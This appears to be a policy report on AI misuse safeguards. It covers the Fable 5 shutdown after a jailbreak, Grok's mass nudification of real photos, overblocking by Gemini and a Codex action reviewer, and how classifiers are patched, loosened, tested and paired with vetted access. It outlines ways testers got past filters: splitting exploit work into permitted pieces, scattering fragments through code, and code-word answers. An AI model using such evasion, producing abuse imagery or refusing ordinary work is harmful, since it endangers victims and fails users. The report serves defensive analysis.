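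This argument is weaker because the breach was expected. Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a broader one. Anyone who took those warnings seriously had little reason to think worse of the filter after one more narrow bypass. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. When a congressional committee asked in July whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, and that other departments had not reviewed it because the law did not require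 them to.

Evidence of actual misuse would have changed the case. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised the matter. Anthropic was unusually well placed to check, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and the company kept all traffic for 30 days, so on June 12 it still had every request anyone had sent to the model. Anthropic did not report the result of a search for earlier uses of the method in its June 12 statement or its longer June 30 account. Finding no earlier uses would have answered the most serious allegation, though it would not have proved that nobody had misused the model.

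The dispute was partly about Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concern. Critics suspected a different motive, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. That same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

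### Was the response proportionate?

The government's order in effect cut off public access, the strongest of the responses that CNAS lists. Its best defence is that it was reversible and that officials acted before anyone could be sure how much the bypass exposed. That defence holds only while people are collecting better evidence. Staff had the report and access to other models, so testing whether the technique exposed anything those models could not provide was a matter of hours or days. The defence might therefore justify a weekend shutdown, but not one of 19 days unless the government knew something it has not made public. During the shutdown, anyone who wanted the kind of help described in Amazon's report could get it from GPT-5.5 or from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic continued to sell.

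Asking Anthropic for a fix was much easier to defend. But if the bypass unlocked nothing harmful, as Anthropic says, the new classifier is useful mainly because it makes the filter's boundary more reliable and gets the model back on the market. The downside is that programmers have more of their requests blocked.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that learns of a minor bypass now has reason to fear losing a product if it reports the problem.

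### When the harm comes first: Grok's image editing

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tightened a safeguard in January 2026 after harm on a very large scale. Its chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, where users could post a photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would publish the result. In late December users began asking it in great numbers to undress women and children in real photographs, a practice known as nudification.

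Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, also counted images of men and children and estimated a total of just over three million, including more than 23,000 of children. The center extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about a fifth in either direction.

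X first limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 8. This removed the feature from most users and in theory made the rest easier to identify, but Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist, told Fortune (2026) that false details and temporary payment methods are easy to get. About a week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also block users from generating such images through Grok on X where they are illegal, according to the statement quoted by DW.

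Several organisations then tested the new restrictions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes two rounds of tests by Reuters reporters, who submitted clothed photographs of themselves and each other. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports an analysis by the European non-profit AI Forensics and a single test by Euronews.

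| Tester | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, first round | January 14–16 | Sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| AI Forensics | January 19 | Nudity or sexual activity in most of 2,000 conversations |
| Euronews | January 20 | One request for a sexual image, declined |
| New York Times | By January 22 | Grok's X account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
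| Reuters, second round | January 27–28 | Sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts |

The Reuters tests are the most informative because the reporters told Grok that the people in the pictures had not agreed. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, they had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. The first round began on the day of X's announcement, so the change may not have been fully in place. In the second round, two weeks later, the success rate was 67%, down from 82%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI Forensics result is harder to interpret because Grok permits some adult content and the headline figure does not separate real people from invented ones.

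The restriction worked where X applied it. Grok's public account stopped producing sexual images in large numbers, and public posting had made the abuse so humiliating and widespread. But X had restricted only one way of using the model. Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website. A broader safeguard was possible, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts from Reuters.

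A strict filter on Grok would also have blocked few legitimate requests. Few people have a legitimate need to put a real person in a bikini against that person's wishes, whereas programmers routinely ask for help with software flaws. By the cost-ratio rule, the case for a strict filter was therefore far stronger for Grok than for Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 was withdrawn entirely, while Grok was partially restricted. Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines also acted too soon when they lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement. The European Commission instead said it would assess the changes and opened an investigation.

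### Gemini and Codex

Outsiders can learn little about a safeguard change that a company does not explain, as complaints about Google's Gemini app in August 2026 show. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, traces the complaints to a version released around August 26. Users reported that the app refused ordinary fiction and, in one case, treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's Google Play Store rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

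The release note, as quoted in the blog, mentioned only the latest advances from Google's models. Users may have encountered a stricter filter, a new model that refuses more often, or both. The blog doesn't establish that Google was reacting to misuse. It also gives two dates a month apart for one of its main pieces of evidence, and the later date is after the post was published. The complaints are good reason to suspect overblocking, but they can't show how common it was.

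The record for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is somewhat better. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in which a second AI agent decides, in place of the user, whether to approve risky actions. It reviews any step that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it may act freely. The reviewer guards against harmful actions by the agent rather than harmful users, but it can make the same two errors as a misuse filter.

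According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a personal blog, OpenAI released new instructions for the reviewer on July 9, 2026, and the reviewer then began to treat routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old version on July 13. The post quotes a release note in which OpenAI says it was rolling back a "prompting regression", a change to the instructions that had made the system worse. The quoted note doesn't describe what went wrong, so the account of the false positives depends on the blog post. The account is plausible because OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists sending private data to untrusted destinations among the actions the reviewer should block, and an upload of private code looks the same unless the reviewer has information that the user trusts the destination.

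### Why a narrow patch blocks more than the reported attack

A company that learns of a jailbreak usually has a handful of examples, and an attacker could get around a block on those exact prompts by changing a few words. Developers therefore use a language model to write many variations on the examples and train a classifier to block them all. The classifier learns what the variations have in common and blocks other requests that share it.

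Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response*. They gave several defences one example of each jailbreaking strategy and had a model generate similar jailbreaks for training. The best defence cut the attackers' success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the kinds of jailbreak it had seen, and by more than 15 on other kinds. The training therefore generalises, but it is less effective the more a jailbreak differs from the examples. Anthropic's figure of over 99% likewise applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and the rate for methods that only resemble it could be much lower.

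Even for the reported technique, a 99% block rate gives less protection against a persistent attacker than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that detects one version will tend to detect the next. Still, a patch works best together with monitoring that flags accounts that make repeated attempts.

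The same generalisation produces false positives. A classifier has no access to users' intentions, so it also blocks harmless requests that share the features it has learned. Such requests were bound to be common in the Fable 5 case because, by Anthropic's account, the bypass had produced routine defensive work. Developers can counteract false positives by training the classifier on harmless look-alikes marked as acceptable. In an emergency, they can quickly generate examples of the attack, but good look-alikes have to come from real users' work and need an expert to label them, so the first version of a patch is likely to be too broad. CNAS adds that because attack methods have improved, defenders often have to overcorrect to maintain the same level of safety.

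Suppose programmers send a million requests a day, and 20,000 of them are harmless but closely resemble a reported jailbreak. If a new classifier blocks 10% of these look-alikes and 0.01% of all other harmless requests, it will block 2,000 look-alikes a day and fewer than 100 other harmless requests.

| Harmless requests | Number per day | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 20,000 | 2,000 |
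| All others | 980,000 | 98 |

The safeguard wrongly blocks one in ten look-alikes, although its overall false-positive rate is only 0.21%. Look-alikes make up 2% of the requests but account for about 95% of the wrongful blocks. The average hides this, as it did for the biologists in the earlier invented example.

### Making an emergency change safely

Staff can make a rushed change safer by recording the evidence that prompted it, the behaviour it must stop and the finding that would make it unnecessary. Anthropic's June classifier met part of this standard, since it responded to a specific report and the company tested it against the technique described there. By Anthropic's account, the government's order did not, because the letter left out the concern and the company had to guess what would resolve it. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export limits on AI models may sometimes be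 right, objected that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards.

The company can deploy the new classifier immediately and still measure overblocking by having the old one score the same traffic without acting on it. Every request that only the new classifier blocks is an effect of the patch. Suppose that in one day both classifiers flag the same 1,000 coding requests, and the new one blocks 850 more. Reviewers read a random 200 of the 850 and judge four to be harmful. The patch is then stopping about 17 additional harmful requests a day (95% confidence interval: about five to 43) and wrongly blocking about 833, or roughly 49 false positives for each additional harmful request stopped. The company can weigh that ratio against how bad it thinks it is to miss a harmful request. If Anthropic had published such a count in July, programmers could have judged the tradeoff themselves.

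This ratio will change, so someone has to review it on a fixed date. Attackers may have given up the technique, or weaker models may now be able to do what it unlocked. For the gravest risks, the block should stay in place after that date until someone decides whether to keep it, because attackers could wait for an announced expiry date and then return. For minor risks, automatic expiry is enough.

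OpenAI could undo its Codex change within four days because it still had the earlier version and, as far as anyone has reported, that version had no newly discovered vulnerability. According to the release note, the restored components included the reviewer's policy, request format and tool behaviour. If OpenAI had saved only the old instructions, they might no longer have worked with the rest of the system. Anthropic could not have restored its previous classifier in the same way, since that classifier let through the technique that had just led to the model's withdrawal. After a security fix, companies usually have to reduce overblocking with a narrower classifier, and staff need to start collecting harmless requests that resemble the misuse for it on the day they release the broad one.

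## How can a safeguard be loosened without letting more harm through?

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed a filter that had blocked almost all biology questions. In tests across the company's products, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

### Narrowing the biology filter

Staff began the update by revising the classifier's constitution, its written rules, to describe benign uses in detail. Anthropic says the classifier should now allow uses such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course, along with more of healthcare professionals' clinical work.

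The detail in the rules matters because developers write the training examples from them. If a rule only forbids help with dangerous pathogens, developers will write many harmful examples that mention bacteria but few harmless ones, and a classifier trained on them may learn to block any mention of bacteria. If the rule also exempts lab results, developers will add harmless reports that name the same organisms, so the classifier has to learn to separate harmful from harmless text by something other than those names.

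Anthropic asked experts to comment on the new rules, and they could identify harmless material the rules would block and dangerous material they would allow. A doctor might point out that a routine blood culture report names a pathogen and the antibiotics that fail against it, and a virologist might know which textbook topic leads quickly to something dangerous. The announcement does not name the experts or report their objections.

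Anthropic says retraining moved the classifier's boundary and made the classifier better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Moving the boundary alone would have let through more requests of every kind.

The company also chose a sensible place to loosen the safeguard. Learning how to read a cholesterol test doesn't help someone make a weapon, so even many mistakes on such questions would do little harm. But attackers can disguise harmful requests as exempted uses. Someone who wants to know which mutations defeat a drug can pose as a worried patient or present the question as homework. Tests of the new classifier should therefore include harmful requests disguised as each of the newly exempted uses, since openly harmful requests would not test the part that changed.

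Overblocking continued after August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic expected some false positives to remain because it kept a safety margin.

### A new line in cybersecurity

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it reported about 60% fewer cyber interventions. Part of the drop came from allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 still blocks such searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers receive, as well as penetration testing and exploit writing.

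Anthropic's reason is that defenders usually have the source code of the systems they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. The new rule relies on this difference, which a classifier can detect from the request without knowing who is asking. The difference is an imperfect guide because anyone can download the source code of open-source software, which runs much of the internet, and some honest researchers have only a binary.

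Test results in the same system card also support drawing the line there. One test asked models to find a vulnerability in open-source projects and then build the first parts of an exploit. The other asked them to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Anthropic ran both on Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 without the cyber safeguards.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
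| Open-source projects: found at least a memory-safety crash | 79.4% of trials | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source projects: reached the top exploit score | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: built a full exploit | 52.4% of trials | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models find flaws about equally well, and Opus 5 already did so for the general public, so letting Fable 5.1 do the same probably gave attackers little new help. The newer model is better at turning flaws into attacks, which the filter still blocks. However, this argument relies on a single test of flaw finding, which records whether a model found a flaw, not how serious or well hidden it was.

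### Why a 60% fall can mean different things

A filter may make fewer blocks because its rule, its threshold or its classifier's accuracy changed, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. To show why this matters, the invented figures below compare two replacements for a filter that made 1,000 blocks.

| Blocked requests | Old filter | New filter A: narrower rule, better classifier | New filter B: same rule, higher threshold |
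|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Dual use, permitted only by A's rule | 300 | 0 | 130 |
| Benign | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

Both companies could announce 60% fewer interventions. B's users might be happier, since B blocks fewer benign requests, but B also lets through 30 harmful requests that the old filter stopped. A lets through none of these, although it has permitted 300 dual-use requests, and whether that does harm depends on who sent them. An outsider would need the counts for each type of request, as well as the total, to tell A from B.

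The baseline for Anthropic's 60% is also unclear. The company compares Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which by September included the stricter classifier added in July. Part of the improvement may therefore come from undoing that tightening. That can't explain all of it, because in the system card Anthropic also expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

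The evidence on benign coding is better than the headline figure. Staff sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. A sample of Fable 5's own traffic could have missed many of the people with the most to gain from looser classifiers, because security engineers who kept getting blocked may have stopped asking it about security.

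### What the system card reports about misses

The cyber chapter of the Fable 5.1 system card reports several tests relevant to how often harmful requests get through, but it does not give the share that get through in real use.

The simplest test measures recall, the share of known harmful examples that the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they score at or near the maximum. A test that easy can reveal a disastrous loosening but not a slight one. It also covers only examples that Anthropic collected, and real attackers may phrase their requests differently.

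Using an automated attacker makes the test harder and allows a direct comparison with the earlier filter. A language model without safeguards acts as a human attacker and can call the protected model up to 400 times. It can detect when the safeguards block it, return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and notifying a control server, and software checks whether the attacker achieved it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. This is the most relevant published result because it tests the old and new safeguards against an attacker that adapts. The test covers activities that both rules forbid, so it cannot show whether attackers gain from what the new rule allows.

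Human testers from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. The model never produced a complete exploit by itself. In ten sessions, however, the testers split the task into pieces that were each permitted, such as a fix, a test for the fix or an explanation of a type of flaw, without telling the model the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, because a second, weaker model supplied the missing parts.

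A count of forbidden requests that got past the classifier would include none from those ten sessions, because the help came through content that the rule permits. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have achieved comparable results unaided. If so, the loss is small, but that depends on what other models can do, not on the filter.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used an automated attacker to ask the model 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even if the harmful questions were a random sample of what attackers ask, no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three.

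### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released the next version on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos. Press reports describe another large drop in blocking but differ on which requests the figure covers. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block safe prompts.

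A 55% cut in all blocks would leave the old filter in the invented table with 450 blocks, while a 55% cut in blocks on benign requests alone would leave 670. For the same reason, multiplying the September and November percentages would not reliably give the total improvement since June. Fable 5.2 still blocks most research biology questions and many cybersecurity ones, and sends them to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

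A filter that is as strong as before may also protect less, because the model behind it has improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for demanding scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the filter misses as many harmful requests as last year but each answer saves an attacker twice as much work, harm increases even at the same error rate.

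Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold, which concerns help that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that this kind of testing will give advance warning of a model that does reach it. That is a reason to recheck a loosened filter at every model upgrade, even if nobody has changed the filter.

User complaints, however, give a company a commercial motive to choose filter B. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

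### Making the classifier better at both errors

To reduce both missed misuse and overblocking, developers have to give the classifier better examples, more information or more computing time for hard cases. Moving its threshold cannot reduce both errors.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, show that training and tuning can make a safeguard refuse far fewer harmless requests while still blocking most jailbreak attempts. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early prototype, but it refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Compared with using no classifiers, a later version raised refusals by less than half a percentage point and cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the compute needed for each answer by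 23.7%.

Determined people are harder to stop than the machine-written attacks on which the later version scored well. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system. Within about a week, four participants had got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A loosened filter could likewise pass a test on a fixed set of attacks and still fail against people.

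To train the Fable 5.1 cyber classifiers, staff altered a collection of harmful exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. Automated attackers then looked for ways past the classifiers, and staff added the successful attacks to the training data and repeated the process. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on a computer, because those make large-scale abuse possible. Harmless examples need the same care, because a classifier trained on many attacks on login systems and few ordinary repairs to them will be hard to evade but will also block the repairs.

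A second improvement is to have the classifier evaluate the whole exchange. The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and attackers exploited this separation. Some scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and asked the model to put them together. Others had the model answer in code words, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless when read alone. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a classifier that evaluates each answer in the context of the preceding conversation. Context can also show that an answer is harmless, as when a list of toxic chemicals responds to a question about which cleaning products a parent should lock away.

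Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic's two-stage system uses a lightweight first check to select which exchanges to escalate. In the trial on real traffic, it escalated only 5.5% of them, which by itself would cut the second stage's compute by a factor of about 18. With the other improvements, Cunningham and colleagues put the total reduction at a factor of 40 compared with running their whole-exchange classifier on everything.

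Using two classifiers in sequence can reduce false positives because the first can wrongly flag many requests without blocking them. The invented service's single classifier caught 950 of 1,000 harmful requests a day and wrongly blocked about 50,000 legitimate ones. Suppose instead that a first check that uses little compute flags 550,000 of the 10 million daily requests, including 990 of the harmful ones, and a more thorough second classifier examines only the flagged requests.

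| Stage | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap first check | 990 | about 549,000 |
| Careful second check, which blocks 96% of the harmful and 0.9% of the legitimate | 950 | about 4,900 |

The service stops as much misuse as before with a tenth of the false positives. This works only if the second classifier is good at the cases that reach it, which are harder than average. Whatever the lightweight first check fails to flag gets through, however good the second classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues address part of this problem by combining the scores of the two stages, so that an attacker who reaches the second has to fool both.

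Neither method would have stopped the Trajectory Labs testers, who split their task across separate conversations. Only monitoring across conversations could connect the pieces, so a company that loosens its classifiers depends more on that monitoring.

### How regulators lift a drug warning

Drug regulators also have to decide when the evidence no longer supports a precaution. In July 2009, the FDA required a boxed warning on the stop-smoking drug varenicline, sold in the United States as Chantix, after reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour. The reports were hard to interpret because people who give up smoking often become irritable or depressed anyway. So the agency also required the manufacturers of varenicline and of bupropion, another stop-smoking drug with the same warning, to run a large trial to settle the question.

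The trial, called EAGLES, randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Roughly half had a history of psychiatric illness, so it included many of the people thought to be most at risk. Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in 2016.

| Moderate or severe psychiatric side effects | Varenicline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | 24 of 999 (2.4%) |
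| Psychiatric history | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) |

In the second group, the difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.4 to an increase of 3.6. The trial ruled out a large increase in risk for these patients, though it did not prove that varenicline was harmless to them. The drug also worked, with about a third of those who took it not smoking in the last weeks of treatment, compared with an eighth on placebo.

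In December 2016 the FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning and kept a less prominent one in the main text. The trial provided little evidence about suicide risk. Nobody taking varenicline died by suicide, but with only about 2,000 people taking it, that is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 670. The boxed warning had been in place for more than seven years and had probably discouraged some smokers from using an effective treatment.

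An AI company can copy the method in part. It can give the looser filter to randomly chosen accounts and compare them with the rest, so that complaints and publicity don't distort the results. It can also deliberately test the cases it fears most, as EAGLES did with psychiatric patients. But misuse is harder to detect than side effects in a trial of smokers, because attackers hide what they are doing.

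The FDA's decision on menopausal hormone therapy was far more disputed. The products had carried boxed warnings since 2003, after the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found that taking oestrogen with progestin raised the risk of breast cancer, heart attack and stroke. In November 2025, the agency said it would remove the warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. It kept the warning about womb-lining cancer on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body.

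There were good arguments for a change. Women in the trial were 63 on average, about ten years older than most women who seek treatment. The boxed warning also covered low-dose vaginal oestrogen, very little of which enters the bloodstream. Many specialists had wanted that warning removed for years.

Critics objected that the agency had treated all the products alike, even though the case for vaginal oestrogen did not show that tablets were equally safe. Officials also promoted benefits for the heart and brain based largely on observational studies, in which women who take hormones tend to be healthier and richer to begin with. The FDA had relied on a panel it chose itself, most of whose members favoured removing the warning, instead of a formal advisory committee, which would have disclosed conflicts of interest and voted. Such a committee had reviewed varenicline's warning and was divided.

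The narrow change, for vaginal oestrogen, was much easier to defend than the broad one, and narrow changes to AI filters are easier to defend too. Allowing elementary biology questions is like the vaginal oestrogen change because it exposes people to very little of what made the precaution necessary. Evidence that a filter can safely allow questions about symptoms does not support allowing questions about virology. Anthropic treated the two separately, but it also picked its own experts and has not published their advice.

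### Running the looser filter silently

The silent comparison suggested earlier for emergency patches can also be used to test a looser filter. The new filter scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions, and staff mainly review the requests that the old filter blocks and the new one would allow.

This comparison makes misses far easier to find. In the earlier example, the looser setting would release about 45,000 legitimate requests a day and 50 harmful ones. An AI reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would raise about 9,900 false alarms if it read everything the service allowed, but about 45 if it read just the released requests. It would also flag however many of the 50 harmful requests it recognised. People could read all the flagged requests in a few hours.

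Staff also need to review requests that the old filter allows and the new one would block. Loosening the threshold creates no such requests, but retraining can, because it may make a classifier worse on one topic while improving it on the rest.

Silent testing doesn't show what would have happened if a blocked request had been answered. Reviewers see the request but not what Fable 5 would have replied, and a vague question can lead to a harmless answer or a dangerous one. The company can generate the missing answer privately, score it and delete it, but it can't reproduce the rest of the conversation, in which the user might have asked for something worse.

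### Releasing in stages

A staged release applies the new filter to a small share of users first, and staff can detect overblocking almost at once. If 1% of the invented service's traffic moves to the looser setting, false positives in that group should drop from about 500 a day to 50, and staff could see the drop on the first day.

Misuse is much harder to measure this way. The same 1% contains about ten harmful requests a day. Of the roughly 300 that arrive over 30 days, the old setting would miss 15 and the looser one 30. Staff could probably detect that difference if they found every miss, but if they found only one in ten, they would expect to see 1.5 cases under the old setting and three under the looser one, and chance would easily hide the difference.

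A small first stage is therefore useful mainly because it limits the damage. A month at 1% lets through 15 additional harmful requests, while a month at full scale lets through 1,500. A company that sees no rise in misuse during the first stage has learned little about the rate of misuse and should not treat that result as proof that the filter is safe.

How a service chooses who gets the looser filter first also matters. If it assigned each request to a filter at random, attackers could repeat a blocked request until it reached the looser one. Assigning each account to one filter prevents this, though an attacker with many accounts can still look for one with the looser filter. When Anthropic tightened its defences against copying of its models in September 2026, it applied one new restriction only to new API accounts and left existing ones for later. A loosening should go in the reverse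 order, starting with long-standing accounts and ending with new ones, because banned users tend to come back with new accounts.

### Deciding in advance when to go back

Staff who have spent months on a new filter will be tempted to explain away signs that it is failing, so they should agree beforehand on what would make them restore the old one. They can set a limit using the sequential test that drug monitors use. For example, if investigators normally confirm two cases a week of misuse that the filter should have stopped, the company could commit to restoring the old filter as soon as the confirmed cases are 20 times more likely under a rate of four a week than under a rate of two.

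| End of week | Cases expected at the old rate | Cases that trigger a return to the old filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |

If the rate had not changed, the company would have at most a 5% chance of reversing the change to the filter by mistake, however long it kept checking. If the rate had doubled, investigators would expect 16 cases by the end of the fourth week, so the alarm would typically take about a month. Investigators have to search equally hard before and after the change, because extra attention to the new filter would uncover extra cases.

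A month's delay is tolerable for spam but much too long for biological weapons. For those, a single event has to trigger the return to the old filter, such as one confirmed case of serious help or a jailbreak that works across many dangerous tasks. The company should also keep the old filter running silently during the release so that it can take over within minutes. Restoring it can't recall dangerous answers that people already have, so for the gravest harms, most of the evidence about the new filter has to come from attacking it before any user reaches it.

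## When should access depend on who the user is?

A filter that reads only the text of a request has to treat everyone who types the same words alike. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a request for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. A thief could use the program to take over a victim's accounts, while a red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses, could use it to learn what a thief could steal. OpenAI's general model refused the request, but a model it offers only to vetted users answered it.

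More ordinary requests are just as ambiguous. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out, a person who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to fix them or exploit them. A single rule for all users will either block people who want to fix vulnerabilities or help people who want to exploit them, so the company needs to know something about who is asking.

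### How vetting changes the best threshold

Suppose that one in 50 public requests to write an exploit, or 2%, comes from an attacker, and that the company considers allowing a harmful request 500 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. The company should then block any request with more than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. That means blocking all of these requests, although 49 out of 50 are legitimate. If vetting users reduces the attackers' share to one in 5,000, or 0.02%, the company should allow all requests from vetted users.

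How far vetting lowers the share depends on whom it admits. If it admits a share m of attackers and a share a of legitimate users, then

odds of harm after vetting = odds of harm before vetting × (m / a).

Here the ratio of attackers to legitimate users starts at 1 to 49 and must fall below 1 to 500, so the process must admit attackers at less than about a tenth of the rate for legitimate users. The figures below are invented.

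| Vetting process | Attackers admitted | Legitimate users admitted | Harmful share of requests | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2% | Block |
| Easy for honest users | 5% | 90% | 0.11% | Allow |
| Hard for honest users | 5% | 40% | 0.25% | Block |

The two vetting processes let in the same number of attackers, but the harder one admits so few defenders that its benefits no longer justify the risk. Paperwork that deters honest applicants can therefore undermine the case for the programme.

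The formula assumes that everyone sends the same number of requests, but a thief with a stolen account may send far more, so protecting accounts matters as much as checking who opened them. If 10,000 vetted users each make 20 exploit requests a day and one thief makes 1,000, about 0.5% of the group's requests are harmful, which is above the threshold again.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for the same approach in biology, where it is hard to tell from inspecting a design what it will do. It proposes borrowing from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities, refuse people under sanctions and monitor what the rest do. The banks' record is not very encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money, though that figure doesn't account for criminals whom the checks deterred.

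### What the cybersecurity programmes offer

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the programme in April as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic has run its Cyber Verification Program since April and has offered three tiers since October. The table shows both programmes around early December 2026.

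| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals, organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business verification, multi-factor login |
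| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of experience, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | The Red Team controls and more, plus a review with the US government |

OpenAI verifies individuals through a company called Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the process includes a government identity document and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak and the user switches it on for a request. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

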